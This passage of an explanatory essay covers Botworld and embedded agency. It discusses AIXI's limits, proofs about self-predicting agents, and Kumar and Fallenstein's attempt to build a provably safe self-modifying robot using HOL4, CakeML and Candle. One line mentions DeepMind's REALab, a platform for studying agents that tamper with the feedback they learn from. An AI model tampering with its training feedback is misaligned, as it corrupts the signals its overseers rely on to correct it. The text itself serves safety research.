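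The reader who had raised the objection then tried to describe a simulated world that contained AIXI's own hardware. He found that AIXI supplies the action at every step, so damage to the simulated processor never changes which action comes next. He conceded the point, but a closer reading of Hutter's definition later left him unsure again.

Another commenter noted that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that stop responding to its output and respond to a successor's instead. AIXI could in principle use such a hypothesis to plan a change to its own program. Other readers replied that this successor would have to be computable, so it could not be AIXI. They also doubted that the hypothesis would gain enough weight in time to be useful, since AIXI would need it before seeing any self-modification.

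### AIXI as a standard of intelligence

Some readers thought Soares was attacking a claim that nobody had made. One said it was well known that AIXI's optimality proof required an ergodic environment, roughly one where an agent can recover from any mistake. Another said AIXItl was superior only to limited programs whose good performance a formal system could prove. A third compared Soares's complaint to calling a nuclear reactor a failure because it was not a bomb.

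Soares replied that he only wanted to show that building an ideal agent was not just a matter of approximating AIXI more and more closely. Several of his critics already agreed with this. He also considered a more modest role for AIXI, as a standard for measuring other agents. The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure gives an agent with policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

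where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Simpler environments count for more, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. But the measure considers only an agent's policy, and so assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. Two robots with the same policy get the same score even if Omega would trade with only one of them.

The Legg-Hutter measure has problems even for agents outside their environment. Simplicity depends on which universal Turing machine, or general-purpose computer, runs the programs, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that Legg-Hutter scores depend on this choice. It also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments: no policy can improve on another in one environment without doing worse in some other. Pareto optimality therefore does not make AIXI special.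 According to the paper, these results undermine all existing optimality results for AIXI. They weaken the claim Soares was attacking, but they also make AIXItl's failure against Omega less surprising.

### Proofs from 2025

One reader of the 2014 discussion thought claims about what AIXI can or cannot do should come with equations. Cole Wyeth and Hutter supplied some in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which studies "joint AIXI", the variant that also predicts its own actions.

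Wyeth and Hutter started with a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive value. But these sequences are uncomputable, and the proof picks them to make the predictor fail. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

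Wyeth and Hutter also showed that joint AIXI can eventually learn to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. This requires rescaling the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1, so that they add up to 1. They doubted that the result would extend to environments with an element of chance, but left the question open. They preferred reflective AIXI, a variant that uses a special oracle to consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself, though they noted that it was still unclear how this agent would deal with recursive self-improvement.

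*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, develops self-prediction much further. Each hypothesis in its framework is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment, so the agent's own choices can be evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of such an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each can expect the other to make the same choice, which makes cooperation rational. In Botworld's version, both robots would move and each player would get $2, without either robot reading the other's code. With reflective oracles or a related construction, these hypotheses can include universes that contain the agent itself, while joint AIXI's hypotheses may not include them.

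Neither result covers a game like Precommitment. The framework explicitly excludes cases in which an agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter's theorems are about predicting what the environment will do after a given series of actions. If Rob ran joint AIXI or a self-predicting agent, connected as AIXItl is, Rob would still write only to register 2 and Omega would still refuse to trade. This is an inference from the agents' definitions, and neither paper proves it. Better self-prediction might help Rob understand why Omega refused, but Rob would still need a way to change its other registers.

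## What later researchers did with Botworld

AIXItl failed against Omega because it could not change its robot's program. The main later project in Botworld concerned a robot that can change its program and has to do so safely. Ramana Kumar, a specialist in computer-checked proofs, worked on it with Fallenstein. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), they described the task as building a Botworld robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot survives.

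### A robot that checks its own proposals

The design came from Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, which described an agent with a suggester and a verifier. The suggester is a sophisticated program that looks for good actions, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier is a program simple enough to trust. The agent follows a default policy whenever the suggester offers nothing acceptable.

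When Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) presented *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* again, at a theorem-proving conference in Obergurgl, they gave the steps for a Botworld robot:

1. The robot runs its default policy, which returns a command $a$ and a program $\pi$ to run afterwards.
2. It passes these and its latest observation to the suggester, which returns an alternative command $a'$, an alternative program $\pi'$ and a theorem about them.
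3. The verifier checks that the theorem has the right form.
4. The robot adopts the alternative if the theorem passes, and the default otherwise.

The theorem must state that the alternative is at least as good as the default:

$$u(h(\pi', a')) \ge u(h(\pi, a))$$

Here $h$ is a description of the world with a hole where the robot's choice goes. Filling the hole with a choice gives the game that would follow, and $u$ is the utility of that game. Suppose the default is to pass, and utility is the value of the cargo that reaches the home square. If the suggester proposes lifting a cargo, it has to prove that the cargo at home will end up worth at least as much as if the robot had passed. If the proof contains a mistake, the robot passes.

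The guarantee is relative to the default, so a robot with a disastrous default may still do disastrous things. Fallenstein and Soares suggested "do nothing" as a default for a powerful AI, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

### Why a robot cannot trust a successor like itself

The alternative includes a program, so the same test applies when the suggester proposes a successor. But the parent usually can't work out everything its successor will do, because the successor may have a better suggester and will observe things the parent has not seen. It has to reason from the successor's design instead. Fallenstein and Soares set out the argument it would need:

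- The successor's default is at least as good as the parent's.
- Whatever the successor observes, it will either follow its own default or do something that it has proved to be at least as good.
- Whatever the successor has proved is true.
- Therefore, creating the successor is at least as good as following the parent's default.

Their calculation allows for the chance that the Cartesian boundary breaks down before the successor can act, as it would if another robot destroyed it. The difficulty is in the claim that the successor's proofs are true. Let $T$ be the formal system in which the parent checks proofs, and $T'$ the system its successor will use. The parent needs to prove, for statements $\varphi$ about the successor's actions, that if $T'$ proves $\varphi$ then $\varphi$ is true:

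$$T \vdash \Box_{T'}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box_{T'}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ has a proof in $T'$.

If the successor has the same design as the parent, $T$ and $T'$ would presumably be the same system. But when $\varphi$ is the false statement $0 = 1$, the formula amounts to $T$ proving that it will never prove $0 = 1$, and therefore proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system this strong can do that only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that any action is safe.

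Restricting the formula to harmless-looking statements does not help. Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ proves $\varphi$. The parent wants to apply the formula to the statement that an action is at least as good as the successor's default. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove this of every action, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

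Fallenstein and Soares also showed the danger of an agent trusting its later self too much. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing, its later self will either press the button or find a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it cannot prove that its later self is trustworthy, so it presses the button at once.

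One could object that real AI systems will not choose their actions by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares accepted that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but thought it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They also noted that an earlier system, which used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid Löb's theorem, had run into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

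### Descending trust

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system than its parent's. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. $T_1$ adds axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ adds the same for $T_1$, and so on. Each system can then trust the one below it without having to trust itself. A family that starts at $T_2$ has three generations:

| Generation | Checks proofs in | Can trust a successor that uses |
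|---|---|---|
| Parent | $T_2$ | $T_1$ |
| Child | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| Grandchild | $T_0$ | None of these systems |

The grandchild cannot justify a successor of its own by this argument. It can follow its default or switch to a program so simple that it can predict the program's actions directly. Keeping its present program would need the same justification as choosing a successor, because Fallenstein and Soares treated an agent that stays the same as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. That identical agent would also use $T_0$, which cannot prove its own soundness.

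Kumar and Fallenstein's slides start at $T_{100}$, so the trust still runs out eventually. Fallenstein had also found an infinite sequence of systems where each can trust the next, so the trust never runs out. This works only for statements that a computer could check step by step, such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world" for every $t$. It does not work for "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite wait can refute that.

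### Model polymorphism

For Botworld, Kumar and Fallenstein chose a different technique, called model polymorphism. It comes from a report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on "Vingean reflection", or reasoning about agents more capable than oneself. Model polymorphism leaves the level of trust unspecified. The parent's suggester proves that a successor is safe at any level $t$, for as many further changes as that level can cover, instead of proving that it is safe at a specific level such as 99.

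Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* uses the example of an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. If every update had to keep the original replacement mechanism, engineers could verify that mechanism just once. The problem is harder when an update may change the mechanism, including the part that checks proofs.

Let $\mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$ mean that version $v$, and any versions it allows to replace it, behave safely for $t$ updates. Let $A(t)$ be an assumption that gets stronger as $t$ increases. Before the system installs version $v$, it demands a proof that $A(t)$ implies $\mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$ for every $t$. Fallenstein and Kumar's method can then establish the following:

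$$\Box\big(\forall t.\; A(t) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t, v)\big) \;\rightarrow\; \forall t.\; \big(A(t+1) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t, v)\big)$$

Trusting a proof therefore uses up one level, since the conclusion needs $A(t+1)$ and the proof needed only $A(t)$. But installing an update also leaves one fewer update to prove safe. Suppose the original version has to be safe for two updates, and $A(2)$ holds. When it installs a new version, the formula with $t = 1$ shows that the new version is safe for one update, which is all that remained to prove. The same reasoning works for any number of updates, so nobody has to choose a starting level. The original version also meets the condition it sets for its replacements, so it can approve a successor that uses the same mechanism.

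The argument relies on a strong mathematical assumption, $A(t)$, which states roughly that there are $t$ strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. To cover every number of updates, the argument needs $A(t)$ for every $t$. Assuming a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, would be enough, and Fallenstein and Kumar pointed out that set theorists do this fairly often. "Provably safe" here therefore means provably safe if these cardinals exist.

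### Building the robot in HOL4

According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein thought studying only the mathematical theory might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay. The practical work began in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic and checks every step. Fallenstein and Kumar described a copy of this logic inside HOL4. They then wrote about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof scripts, that automatically shows that a statement means the same thing inside the copy as outside it. Given the assumption about large infinities, HOL4 could then conclude that a statement was true if the copy could prove it.

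The next step was to build agents that reasoned this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a grant of $36,750 for Kumar to implement a toy model of them. The project turned out to be much bigger than a toy model, so Kumar and Fallenstein changed their goal from building the robot to finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from making it possible, and improving that technology where they could.

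Their slides from January 2017 list what existed by then:

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation | Available |
| Botworld's rules in HOL4 | Written |
| Suggester-verifier robot | Designed, with a partial proof of correctness |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
| Candle, a theorem prover with a proof of its own correctness | In progress |

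The robots in this version of Botworld run CakeML programs instead of constree. A mathematical function defines how each state of the world leads to the next, so a proof about a robot can refer to the exact consequences of its commands.

One difficulty was getting the robot to run its suggester. A verified program can easily call a part of itself, but the suggester is a separate piece of code that the robot receives as data. CakeML had no verified "eval" command for running such code, and how to define and verify one was still a research question. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore pasted the suggester's program directly into the suggester-verifier's.

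The size of the proofs was another problem. A suggester's proof is about what will happen in Botworld, so it needs a complete copy of Botworld's rules, along with the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. These definitions all had to go into the inner copy of the logic, and the running time of Fallenstein and Kumar's library grew faster than the number of definitions. They had started on an alternative that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms, which they considered partial progress.

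They concluded that a self-improving Botworld robot looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. The slides give an estimate of 4 person-years, in addition to the more than 25 already put into the prerequisites.

### What became of the robot

*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) includes an interview with Kumar, who had moved to DeepMind by the time it was published in March 2019. Looking back, he called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. He said the team had built "a lot of the requisite infrastructure" and had a better idea of what a prototype would take. This implies that they had not finished the robot, and there seems to be no later report that anyone did.

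Two of the missing tools now exist. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, Sewell, Myreen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) added a verified Eval command to CakeML, which lets a program compile and run new code while it is running. This should remove the need to paste the suggester into the robot. However, Eval never frees the memory that new code takes up, and a program that runs out of memory stops, which would be a problem for a robot that runs for a long time. CakeML's type checker also rejects any program that uses Eval, so the robot's designers would have to prove separately that theirs was safe to run.

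Sewell and colleagues built Eval mainly for Candle, which is also complete. *Candle* (2025) reports a proof, covering the whole system down to the machine code, that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* offers Candle for download. It is fast enough for real work. In one test it loaded a standard library in 98 seconds, compared with about 75 for HOL Light, the unverified prover it copies.

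The 2017 estimate is therefore out of date, but these tools don't provide the rest of the robot. Somebody would still have to make the proofs about Botworld manageable and finish proving that the suggester-verifier is correct. They might also prefer a different design by now. Kumar and Fallenstein had already called in their slides for one that could handle reasoning without proofs, and Kumar told Creighton that logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might be a satisfying alternative.

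### Botworld and later test environments

The clearest sign of Botworld's influence outside this project is a forum post, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, which proposes an automaton in which programmers could test agents on problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It lists Botworld as one of its inspirations, along with Core War, the Game of Life and the real world. The author found Botworld useful but "pretty complex", and thought it would be easier to design programs in something closer to Core War. Some of Botworld's first readers had made the same complaint.

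The proposal also had a problem that Botworld's rules avoid. Agents would score points by collecting dollars, and a commenter objected that this required a fixed boundary for each agent. The author agreed that it felt "fishy" and suggested letting agents paint the money in their own colour instead. Botworld scores players by what is in their home squares, so its rules don't need to specify which robot is a player's agent. Some of the complexity that readers disliked served this purpose.

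Other work shares Botworld's subject but does not show that it drew on Botworld. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* did much more than Botworld to make the subject known. *Embedded World-Models*, the part of their MIRI series about how an agent can represent a world that contains it, discusses AIXI and Orseau and Ring's framework but does not mention Botworld. DeepMind's REALab, a 2020 platform, is for studying agents that can tamper with the feedback they learn from. Kumar worked on both Botworld and REALab, which is weak evidence that Botworld influenced it.

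*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) came closer to Botworld's rules. In its framework, the environment can change an agent's sensors, its means of acting and even its learning algorithm, and can create or destroy agents. Miles programmed three test environments and described three more. Standard reinforcement learning failed on several of his problems. His own algorithm, "just-copy-it", learned to accept helpful changes to itself and avoid harmful ones on some of them, but only under ideal conditions. Unlike most agents in Botworld's games, these agents had to learn from experience which changes were good.

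In *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research @ IC Workshop*, Pepper proposed training agents in games where success depends on revealing their internal states to opponents. Omega demands much the same in Botworld's Precommitment game, but Soares wrote the winning robot by hand, whereas Pepper wanted agents to learn how to do this.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) examines the lower-level world that Soares and Fallenstein had asked readers to imagine. It treats an agent as an automaton simulated inside a larger environment whose cells affect only their neighbours, with the Game of Life as an example. It proves that if the automaton's physical boundary coincides with its inputs and outputs, the agent is equivalent to one in the standard framework that sees only part of its environment. A Cartesian boundary can therefore emerge from a world whose basic rules don't include one. The paper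 does not suggest programming an agent in the Game of Life. Nobody appears to have published new experiments in Botworld in 2025 or 2026.
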